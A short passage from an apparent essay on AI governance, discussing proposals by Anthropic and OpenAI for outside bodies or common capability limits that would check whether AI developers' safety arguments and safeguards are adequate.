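An outside body with a veto over every developer would answer that objection, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed something like it. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. In late 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on AI capabilities, which a company's models could cross only after the company proved that its safeguards were sufficient. They left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company will judge its own proof until someone else has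 the authority to reject it.
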